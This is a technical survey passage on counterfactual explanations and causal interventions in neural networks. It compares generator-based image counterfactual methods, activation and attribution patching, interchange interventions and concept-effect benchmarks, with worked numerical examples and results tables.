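Suppose a linear image model has about 150,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1 and with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one input from 0 to 1 shifts the raw score by only 0.001. But moving every input by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score adds 1.5 to it, enough to take a probability from 0.32 to 0.68. Nobody would notice the difference in the picture. Deep networks aren't linear, but a gradient search often finds similar faint, widespread changes in them.

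*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wachter method to turn a nine into a seven for a small network that classifies handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. The resulting image was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, but the network confidently labelled it a seven. The example accurately reflects the network's behaviour, but it doesn't tell a person which features the network uses to recognise a seven.

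Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactuals and adversarial examples solve the same problem, which is to find the closest input that gets a different label. Wachter and colleagues also noticed this, but gave two reasons why adversarial examples don't explain anything. The first was that attackers use distance functions that spread tiny changes over many inputs. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single, visible pixel is often enough to fool a network, and that this is no better as an explanation. The second was that adversarial images lie outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reply that some still fool a network after being printed and photographed.

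On one account, a change explains a decision only if the altered input is meaningful, as income is and the brightness of one pixel isn't. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* distinguishes the two by their relation to the true label and by how far each may be from the original input. An adversarial example must get a wrong label, while a counterfactual may get a right one. An image of a nine that has been altered so that a model misreads it is adversarial in this sense because it still shows a nine. The overlap between counterfactuals and adversarial examples isn't limited to images. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) derives conditions under which popular methods for generating them are equivalent, and tests its bounds on several real datasets.

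One remedy is to train the classifier to resist adversarial attacks, because gradient searches on such classifiers produce visible changes. However, this tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, and it replaces the model that researchers wanted to explain. Most researchers therefore keep the original classifier and restrict the search.

### Searching the latent space of a generator

A generative model g turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into something that resembles its training data. Instead of altering pixels directly, the search alters the code:

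$$x' = g(z+\delta)$$

It looks for a small δ that gives x′ the chosen label. REVISE, from *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019), does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data into codes and rebuild it. The encoder finds the code of the original input. The program then moves the code down the gradient of a loss that combines the target label with the distance from the original, and stops when the decision flips. Despite the paper's title, this needs white-box access, because the gradient passes through the classifier first:

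$$\nabla_z L = J_g(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_{x'} L$$

The matrix J<sub>g</sub> records how each pixel changes with each number in the code. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by this matrix removes any part that the generator can't turn into a picture, including most adversarial noise.

A two-pixel example shows how searching a generator's latent space can produce a realistic but misleading counterfactual. Suppose pixels a and b are always equally bright in the training images, so a generator learns g(z) = (z, z). The classifier computes 3a − 2b and assigns the label if the score is at least 1. An image with both pixels at 0.5 scores 0.5. The nearest image with the label is about (0.62, 0.42), which is unlike the training images because its pixels differ in brightness. In the latent space, the gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, and the search ends at (1, 1). This image is realistic, but a reader would conclude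 that brightening b raises the score, when brightening b alone lowers it.

Real generators also learn the data imperfectly. In one of REVISE's counterfactuals for a credit customer, the most recent bill was 2,060 but the largest bill of the past six months was 1,549, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues acknowledge.

### StylEx: training the generator with the classifier

An ordinary generator may leave out the details that a classifier uses. StylEx, from *Explaining in Style* (2021), therefore trains a new generator for each classifier. It uses StyleGAN2, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. An encoder turns each photograph into a code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from that code and the classifier's output.

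Training penalises images that look fake and reconstructions that differ from the original photograph. It also penalises reconstructions that change the classifier's output. The gradient of this last penalty passes back through the classifier to adjust the generator.

The next step, a search called AttFind, needs only the classifier's outputs. StyleGAN2 has many "style coordinates", which tend to control separate visual properties, such as the size of a cat's pupils. AttFind moves each coordinate up and down in a set of images and records the change in the target class's raw score. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images which that coordinate already explains, and repeats. To explain one image, the method can change the selected coordinates one after another until the decision flips. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, the result can show a change in eye size.

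The paper compared this with a generator that had no information from the classifier, using 1,000 random images per task. The table gives the share of images whose label flipped after changes to at most ten coordinates.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
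| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

The ordinary generator was good enough for faces, but for retinas it produced only healthy-looking eyes, so no search of its latent space could have shown the signs of disease that the classifier used. A result of 0% is easy to notice, but a generator that leaves out only one of several relevant features will still produce valid counterfactuals, and users will have no warning that a feature is missing.

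### ACE: sending the gradient through a diffusion model

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a rapid shift in the field towards diffusion models and a related technique called flow matching. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and creates new ones by starting from noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use one as a filter in front of the classifier. Their method, ACE, minimises

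$$L\bigl(F_\tau(x');\,y'\bigr) + \lambda\, d(x',x)$$

where F<sub>τ</sub> adds a little noise to the image and removes it again, and L measures how far the classifier is from the target label y′. The program works as follows:

1. It filters the current image, using 5 noise levels out of 50 for small face photographs.
2. It runs the classifier on the filtered image and computes the loss.
3. It sends the gradient back through the classifier and every denoising step to the image, then adjusts the image. It repeats these three steps 50 times.
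4. It marks the regions that changed most, redraws only those with the diffusion model, and restores the original pixels elsewhere.

The filter removes the fine noise that makes up an ordinary adversarial example, so only larger, more visible changes can lower the loss. ACE flipped at least 95% of the labels in its main tests on faces and traffic scenes. It was less reliable on three pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large, varied collection of photographs. For zebras and sorrel horses, it succeeded 47% of the time with L1 distance and 81% with squared distance.

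Other diffusion methods use the gradient differently. DiME, an earlier method by the same researchers, uses it to guide the denoising itself. According to *FiRe* (2026), this takes a lot of computation because the classifier needs a clean image at each stage, which usually means running all the remaining denoising steps each time. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) adds a second classifier that resists adversarial attacks, to keep the changes meaningful, but some features in the image may then come from that classifier. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids needing an extra noise-resistant classifier by building the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of human-readable concepts. This suits a new system better than one already in use.

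### TIME: image counterfactuals from labels alone

TIME, from *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), needs only the classifier's predictions. It adds new words to the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, by adjusting the numbers that represent each word until Stable Diffusion can use it to reconstruct a set of images well. TIME first learns a word for the general look of the classifier's training images. It then sorts those images by the classifier's predicted label and learns another word for each class.

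To explain why a classifier labels a face as smiling, TIME partly turns the photograph into noise with an almost exactly reversible procedure, using a prompt that contains the word for "smiling". It then removes the noise using the word for "not smiling", while steering away from the original word. If the label doesn't flip, it repeats the process with more noise or stronger steering.

Jeanneret and colleagues compared TIME with ACE and DiME on the same classifiers. The ACE figures here are for the version with L1 distance.

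| | TIME | ACE | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the classifier | Predictions | Gradients | Gradients |
| Preparing the generator | Hours | Days | Days |
| Labels flipped: smile | 97.1% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Labels flipped: age | 89.9% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Labels flipped: stop or drive on | 81.8% | 99.9% | 90.5% |
| Facial attributes changed: smile | 2.97 | 1.56 | 2.63 |
| Facial attributes changed: age | 4.19 | 1.53 | 2.10 |
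| Trillions of operations per image | 98 | 279 | 1,004 |
| Seconds per image | 45 | 62 | 163 |

Black-box access therefore didn't reduce the success rate on smiles, and TIME needed the least computation per image. However, it changed more than it needed to, and in the traffic scenes it altered most of the picture. Black-box access also doesn't remove the need for data, since TIME learned its words from the full set of training images. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes another black-box method that learns about the classifier from a single image, but this method needs a generator trained on the same dataset or a similar one.

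### What the generator adds

A generator determines which changes are possible and which occur together, so a convincing picture may show what the generator has learned about a class instead of what the classifier uses. TIME is especially prone to this because it uses the classifier only to sort the images. If the people labelled as smiling also tend to wear make-up, the invented word can include make-up even if the classifier ignores it. When the label flips, something in the new picture mattered to the classification, but not every visible change necessarily did. Gradients reduce the problem but don't remove it, as the two-pixel example shows.

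An experiment by Joshi and colleagues helps to separate the classifier's influence from the generator's. They trained one hair-colour classifier on ordinary face photographs and another only on black-haired men and blond women. For each classifier, they changed people's hair colour and checked the results with a separate gender classifier. The apparent gender switched in 43% of cases for the biased hair classifier and 17% for the other. Both used the same generator, so the difference comes from the hair classifiers. Either the classifier or the generator could account for the 17%, because most blond people in the ordinary photographs were women too and either could have learned the link.

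Testing the suggested change on a real photograph is a more direct check. ACE's pictures suggested that frowning makes the age classifier more likely to label a face "old", and that high cheekbones and red cheeks make the smile classifier more likely to label it as smiling. Jeanneret and colleagues photographed one person with and without a frown, and the frown changed the label from young to old. The smile classifier also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its confidence. These tests used only a handful of photographs, but none of them involved a generator.

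*GRAIL* (2026), a paper on time-series data, warns that a more powerful generator can raise an explanation's measured faithfulness while blurring the distinction between realistic and unrealistic changes that the measurement depends on. Its own generator gave poorly calibrated predictions for the kinds of data on which its explanations scored as most faithful.

### ECCCo: only as realistic as the model allows

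Altmeyer and colleagues also ran REVISE on the handwritten nine, and got a much more convincing seven. The network gave a high probability of being a seven to both this image and the one that still looked like a nine. Both counterfactuals are valid, so we can't use validity to decide which better describes the network. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore propose stricter definitions. A counterfactual for class y⁺ is plausible if it could be a sample from the real data of that class, p(x | y⁺). It is faithful if it could be a sample from p<sub>θ</sub>(x | y⁺), the distribution the model has learned for the class.

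A classifier doesn't normally produce inputs, but its scores can guide a sampler. Altmeyer and colleagues define the energy E<sub>θ</sub>(x | y⁺) as minus the raw score for the class, so inputs with high scores have low energy. Starting from random values, the sampler repeatedly moves downhill and adds noise r:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon_j r_j$$

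The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the class. In the two-pixel model, the samples would cluster near a = 1 and b = 0, where the score is highest, although no real image looks like that. A faithful counterfactual should reveal this quirk of the model, which REVISE would hide.

Their method, ECCCo, searches for a counterfactual by minimising

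$$L(x',y^+) + \lambda_1 d(x,x') + \lambda_2 E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual label and distance terms. The energy term draws the counterfactual towards what the model has learned. The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty. It uses held-out data to find the labels that remain plausible for x′ under the model, and grows when there is more than one. The search needs the classifier's gradients but no generator.

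The experiments covered eight datasets and several kinds of network. The results below are for California Housing, a tabular dataset. The joint energy models in the lower half learned to generate realistic data as well as to classify it. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
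| | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |

The plausibility of REVISE's counterfactuals came from the generator, so they were almost equally plausible for both kinds of model, even though the ordinary networks had learned a much less realistic representation of the data. ECCCo's counterfactuals were far more plausible when the model itself had learned the data well, which is how the method is meant to work.

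The evidence that ECCCo is more faithful is weaker. On the ordinary networks, it reduced unfaithfulness by only 9% compared with the Wachter method. On handwritten digits, the scores were 0.243 and 0.247 for a simple network, and ECCCo and REVISE both scored 0.248 for a convolutional one. The test also favours ECCCo, because it lowers the energy directly and the reference samples have low energy.

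A more serious problem with the definition is that two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every input can have different "faithful" counterfactuals. Adding the same number to the raw score of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number varies from image to image, but it changes the energies and therefore the samples. What a classifier "has learned about the data" is therefore partly an accident of training, unless the training gave the raw scores a meaning, as it did for the joint energy models.

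### Putting plausibility first

*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) takes the opposite approach. It looks for the input with the highest probability of the target class, among inputs that are close to the original and reasonably likely under the real data. It uses "fidelity" to mean this likelihood under the real data, while Altmeyer and colleagues use the word for agreement with the model.

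There is a good argument for this approach. Jeanneret and colleagues note that if an altered image contains a strange artefact, nobody can tell whether the label changed because of the feature in question or because the image no longer resembles anything in the training data. If a model will only receive images whose two pixels match, its response to a = 1 and b = 0 may not matter to its users, though it would matter to someone checking how the model behaves when the data change.

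Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, require that the change be plausible and that the classifier respond to it strongly. They warn that even realistic images can be adversarial, because a classifier's score has small local quirks among them too. They also consider it more important for a counterfactual to reveal the right features than to look good.

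The SCE method trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, but stops only when the original classifier's decision flips. It also blocks changes it has already used, so a second counterfactual has to show something new. The smoothing favours broad trends over narrow quirks, even though a developer may need to find those quirks.

The conflict would disappear if the model had learned only realistic features. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) aims for this by generating counterfactuals while the model trains and using them to adjust it. This can improve future models but can't explain a decision an existing model has already made.

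### Finding and repairing spurious features

Counterfactual images can also help correct a model. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) do this with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). If a classifier learns to recognise blond hair from data with very few blond men, it may treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. A search for a "not blond" version of a blond woman may then produce a blond man.

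CFKD shows the original and the counterfactual to a teacher, who decides whether the relevant feature has changed. Here the hair is still blond, so the teacher rejects the counterfactual. CFKD then adds the counterfactual to the training data with the label "blond", retrains the classifier, and repeats the process. The teacher needs to know what blond hair looks like but doesn't need to suspect that gender is the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept in each counterfactual, which makes the teacher's judgment easier.

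Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets, including faces with a copyright tag that was correlated with smiling, cancer slides from hospitals with different scanners, and microscope images of rat ovaries. They report that CFKD outperformed the alternatives on all five, with the largest gains when data were scarce and the spurious correlation was strong. The alternatives included methods that give more weight to rare groups and methods that use attribution maps to suppress a suspicious feature. Attribution maps can't highlight a missing feature and may not reveal that a model depends on an object's size or on the colour balance.

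Bender and colleagues also used the same diffusion model to create extra training images without using the classifier's decisions. These realistic images helped less than CFKD did, which suggests that CFKD's counterfactuals contained real information about the classifier's mistakes.

Choosing when to stop is difficult because the validation data often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. CFKD therefore uses the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, so the measure depends on how reliable the teacher is. For large experiments, Bender and colleagues replaced human teachers with an "oracle", such as a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. Someone repairing a real system rarely has such an oracle, so a person has to review the images, which Bender and colleagues consider impractical for thousands of them.

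## Counterfactual changes inside the network

The methods in the last two sections change the input and observe the new output. Anyone with a network's weights can also keep the input fixed, overwrite one activation partway through the calculation, and let the later layers continue from there. This shows what the output would have been if that activation had been different, which black-box access can't show. The network computes this output exactly, without a surrogate or generator. Interpreting the output is harder than computing it, because it depends on the value that replaces the activation.

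### Ablation

Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero, as Ablation-CAM does with whole feature maps. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives that method's weight for map n and class c as the share of the score lost without the map:

$$\alpha_n^c = \frac{S_c - S_{c,n}}{S_c}$$

In the 2×2 example from the Grad-CAM section, this gives map 1 a weight of −4 and map 2 a weight of +5.

Khadka and colleagues consider zero a natural replacement for an activation in image networks because it stands for the absence of a feature. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) regard the activation's average over a dataset as a slightly more principled choice for language models, because zero has no special meaning there.

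Ablating an activation removes all the information it carries, whichever replacement value is used. When a language model processes "The Colosseum is in", one activation may reflect both the language of the text and the identity of the landmark. If ablating it stops the model from answering "Rome", the experiment doesn't show which of the two the answer depended on.

### Activation patching

Activation patching changes less at a time by copying an activation from a run on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

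1. Run the model on the original input and store its activations.
2. Run it on a contrasting input, such as "The Louvre is in", and record the score for the original answer.
3. Run it on the contrasting input again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value.

Suppose the original input scores 0.9, the contrasting input 0.2, and the contrasting run with one activation copied in 0.75. The recovered share is

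$$\frac{0.75-0.2}{0.9-0.2} \approx 79\%$$

If the model's cut-off is 0.5, this one activation is also enough to flip the decision.

Copying the activation the other way, from the contrasting run into the original one, may give a very different result. If the original input still scores 0.85 with the contrasting activation in place, the score has dropped by only 0.05 of the 0.7 difference between the two runs, or 7%. The original activation is then nearly sufficient for the original score but not necessary, presumably because another part of the network carries the same information.

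Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between restoring and corrupting parts of a network. If an answer needs both A and B, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If A or B is enough, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect. The recovered shares don't add up to 100%, since in the second case A and B each recover the whole answer.

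Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect of a change by the difference between the raw scores of the two competing answers, because measuring the probability of the correct answer can miss components that work against that answer.

### Interchange interventions

Patching shows that an activation affects the network's output, but not what the activation represents. An interchange intervention tests a specific hypothesis about what it represents. The researcher writes down a causal model, a small diagram of the steps the network might take to reach its answer, and matches one variable in the diagram to a part of the network.

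Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first computes a + b, stores the result in a certain activation, and then adds c. For the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation, and inserts it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the proposal is right, the activation now holds 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 9 would suggest that the activation held only a, and 15 that it held the complete sum. If the output stays at 6, the later layers don't use the activation for this task.

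Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high accuracy supports the proposal for the tested pairs but does not prove that the causal model is exactly right.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports intervention results for a well-known account of how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". On this account, some attention heads (units that move information between words) suppress the repeated name, and later heads copy the remaining one to the output. Interventions on the copying heads gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the suppressing heads, so the account describes the copying step much better than the suppressing step. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a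 way to follow up such a result by finding the inputs on which a proposed causal model holds completely.

A variable may also be spread across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a linear map A that gathers it into a few coordinates, swaps those coordinates, and maps the result back:

$$\hat{h} = A^{-1}\bigl((I-D)\,A\,h^{\text{target}} + D\,A\,h^{\text{source}}\bigr)$$

Here h is a list of activations, and the matrix D selects the coordinates to swap. The restriction to linear maps is essential because, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They reached 100% accuracy on the name task with language models whose weights were still random. A high score from a very flexible map is therefore not evidence that the network implements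 the algorithm.

### Estimating the effect of a patch with gradients

Patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, and *AtP* (2024) puts its cost at two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the score y:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

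If the replacement a′ is zero, the estimated fall in the score is the gradient times the activation. HiResCAM's maps show this product for each cell, and Grad-CAM uses the same product with an averaged gradient. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives Grad-CAM as a first-order estimate that compares the pooled feature maps with zero. These heat maps are therefore quick approximations to ablation. In the 2×2 example, the approximation is exact because everything after the feature maps is linear.

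Multiplying the gradient by the change in an activation can give a badly wrong estimate of the change in the score when later layers aren't linear. Suppose an activation a affects the score only through a later unit that adds max(0, a − 3) to it. Raising a from 2 to 5 raises the score by 2, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 2 is zero. Lowering a from 5 to 2 lowers the score by 2, but the estimated fall is 3.

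*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured these errors on 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, so a shortlist of the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

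Zhang and Wang's correction adds a term for the curvature of the score, which takes one more backward pass. It cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% in the easiest case, but raised it from 22% to 47% in another, where the change in activation was too large for the approximation. Splitting that change into five steps reduced the error to 18%. Five steps helped less with factual recall, lowering the error for Llama-3.1-8B only from 53% to 49%.

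Another way to reduce attribution patching's errors is to actually patch a few components and use the measured errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so adding the median error of a small sample to the other estimates improves them. This lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same amount of computation to check the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%.

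The approximation may fail completely for some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and real patching effects in π<sub>0.5</sub>, a model that controls robots (r = 0.09). Researchers who screen components with gradients should therefore patch the ones that appear important to confirm the result, along with a sample of the rejected ones.

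### DD-CAM: a minimal set that preserves the decision

DD-CAM (Khadka et al., February 2026) searches for a small set of internal units that is enough to preserve an image model's decision. The units are feature maps in a convolutional network and patch tokens in a vision transformer. The method uses delta debugging, which programmers use to reduce a crashing input to the part that causes the crash.

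Suppose a network has eight units and needs only units 2 and 4 for its decision. DD-CAM first sets units 1 to 4 to zero, and the decision changes. It then zeroes units 5 to 8, and the decision stays the same, so it discards them. Zeroing either half of the remaining four changes the decision, so it tests those units one at a time and discards units 1 and 3. It stops when removing any single remaining unit would change the decision. To draw a heat map, it weights each remaining unit by how much the score falls without it.

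The result isn't necessarily the smallest such set, and another set might work equally well. For networks that pool their feature maps before a single final layer, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each unit only once, and say it gives the same guarantee. The guarantee can fail when some units count against the decision. If three units contribute +2, +2 and −3 to the lead over the second-placed class, removing either positive unit reverses the decision, so the shortcut keeps both. It then removes the negative unit, after which either positive unit would be enough alone. A second pass would remove the extra unit.

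Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other CAM methods on 2,000 photographs and eight networks. The table shows the average fall in the model's confidence when the heat map masks the image, where a smaller fall is better.

| Networks | DD-CAM | Grad-CAM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 | 13.9% | 15.3% | 15.1% (Recipro-CAM) |
| VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 16.1% | 19.1% | 16.8% (Score-CAM) |
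| Vision transformers (ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16) | 8.3% | 78.5% | 13.8% (Recipro-CAM) |

DD-CAM was best in 15 of 18 comparisons across six measures and three groups of networks. These comparisons overlap because one of the measures combines three of the others. On transformers, Score-CAM did slightly better than DD-CAM on that combined measure (0.810 against 0.799). Grad-CAM's very poor result on transformers may be partly due to the choice of layer, which can change a transformer's map completely.

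On the ordinary convolutional networks, DD-CAM improved only modestly on Grad-CAM but took much longer, at 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image compared with 0.01 to 0.04. Its main advantage is that it tests whether the selected units preserve the decision, which Grad-CAM does not do.

On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's maps overlapped more with the areas radiologists had marked than the best rival's maps did (0.263 against 0.181, where 1 is a perfect match). This measures agreement with radiologists, who may look at different features than the network does.

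### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Copying the first value from the (1, 0) run into the (0, 1) run gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also measured such shifts in practice for three common kinds of intervention, including DAS.

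Many of these shifts in activations are harmless because they don't affect later layers. But an unnatural activation can also trigger a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. If that pathway produces the expected answer, the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that played no part in producing it.

Flagging activations that are far from natural ones, as the software library *reward-lens* (2026) does, did not reliably identify interventions that worked through hidden pathways in tests by Liu and Chen (2026). In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, they planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find which successful interventions had depended on them. The kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses identified those interventions with a ROC-AUC between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model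 and task, where guessing would give 0.5. The ROC-AUC for distance to the nearest natural activation never exceeded 0.62.

Liu and Chen's own test forces neurons further downstream back into the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of values was unnatural. More elaborate versions helped in some of these cases, but none was reliable.

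In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the check can't rule out cases in which every neuron stays within its range, since it caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of that kind.

Learned interventions deserve more suspicion. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on a pronoun task, using models with planted pathways. When the pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5% and slightly lowered the success rate, but they tested the penalty only on GPT-2. Grant and colleagues use a training loss that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. It reduces all shifts away from natural activations, whether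 or not they are harmful.

Copying a layer's whole state from a real run involves no learning, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, so no optimiser can find a shortcut. The network's overall state may still be unnatural, because the activations at other positions come from a different input.

### Dependence on the contrasting input

Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Contrasting the Colosseum sentence with "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while contrasting it with an Italian version finds those that handle the language. Both experiments may miss a component that only registers that the answer should be a place, even if the model can't answer without it.

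The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the subject of a factual sentence, replacing it with another subject and adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. In GPT-2 XL, the largest effects were two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and recommend replacing words to make a contrasting sentence that the model could plausibly receive as input.

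Researchers can repeat the experiment with several contrasts to check how stable a finding is. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes this in a ten-step checklist for auditing patching results, along with trying other scores and random seeds. The answer is still relative to a contrast, so a report of the result should name it. For example, an experiment with the Louvre as the contrast explains why the model said "Rome" instead of "Paris".

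### Compensation by other components

Networks can partly compensate for an intervention. In the name task, ablating a head that copies the name causes backup heads to take over some of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. If a head adds 10 to the raw score and the backup heads restore 7, ablation lowers the score by only 3.

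Researchers can get around this by restoring the head's original activation in the contrasting run, because redundant components then each show an effect. They can also use path patching, which lets the change reach only one chosen later component and so separates direct from indirect effects. A third option is to ablate several components together, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs, so researchers need some idea of which ones to test. DD-CAM limits the number of tests by searching through groups. These methods reveal compensation, but they measure different effects, and none gives a single correct figure for a component's importance.

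### Concept effects in language models

People affected by a decision usually want to know about concepts, such as gender or work experience, rather than attention heads. A concept's effect on one prediction is the model's output for a text in which the concept has changed, minus its output for the original. Estimating this effect requires the changed text or a substitute for it, and researchers have tried both white-box and black-box substitutes.

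CEBaB (Abraham et al., 2022) was the first benchmark for such estimates. People edited short restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts, such as the food or the service, and the resulting change in a model's output served as the reference. Many popular explanation methods did no better than a simple baseline that looked for an existing review with the desired concepts. But the reviews were simple, and a human edit only approximates what the reviewer would have written if the food had been different.

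In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace the human edits with a process they control completely. They define a causal model of the concepts, such as a disease that causes certain symptoms, and have GPT-4o write a text of about 300 words from the resulting values. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and fictional author. The three datasets cover disease detection, job applications and violence against nurses.

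Only the disease data allow a comparison with a white-box method. LEACE, a form of ablation, erases linearly encoded information about a concept from a model's activations. Matching finds a similar text that already has the changed concept. In the table, lower errors and higher order scores are better. The order score measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes affects each class's probability more.

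| Method | Access to the explained model | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | Outputs | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Four other kinds of matching | Outputs | 0.44–0.52 | 0.65–0.70 |
| LEACE | Activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Edits by a language model | Outputs | 0.67 | 0.36 |

All five kinds of matching had lower error than LEACE, the white-box method, and edits by a language model had about the same error as LEACE. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because LEACE's average leaves out GPT-4o, whose activations aren't available, and it covers only one white-box method on one dataset. Still, LIME-LLM also outscored integrated gradients on several measures, and together these results suggest that access to a model's internals doesn't by itself produce a better explanation. Matching does require a collection of texts with known concepts.

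The ranking of the black-box methods depends on the benchmark. On CEBaB, edits by a language model outperformed matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that such edits resemble the human edits CEBaB uses as its reference, especially in short texts. LIBERTy may be biased toward matching, since matching draws its texts from the same artificial process that produced LIBERTy's reference.

LIBERTy's reference effects also include indirect effects. In its job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender may change those too. A lawyer who wants to know whether the same application would have succeeded under a different name needs only the direct effect, which requires a text with the qualifications held fixed.

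*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses black-box concept effects to check a language model's explanations of its own answers. It removes or replaces concepts in a question, measures how the answers change, and compares the influential concepts with those the model's explanation mentions. Because each question allows only a few edits, the paper pools estimates across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size but not necessarily in the same direction. Pooling reduces noise, but it can understate the effect of a concept that matters far more in one question than similar concepts do in others.

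## Testing an explanation against the model

A wrong heat map can look as convincing as a right one, so users have to check explanations against the model itself. Four checks are common, and it makes sense to run them in order. The first is to try the method on a model whose reasoning is known, and the second is to randomise a model's weights. Either can rule out a method before anyone relies on it. The third is to delete the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest, which tests the explanation of a single decision. The fourth is to repeat the explanation under slightly different conditions, which shows how much of it is noise. Only the second check requires access to the weights of the model being explained.

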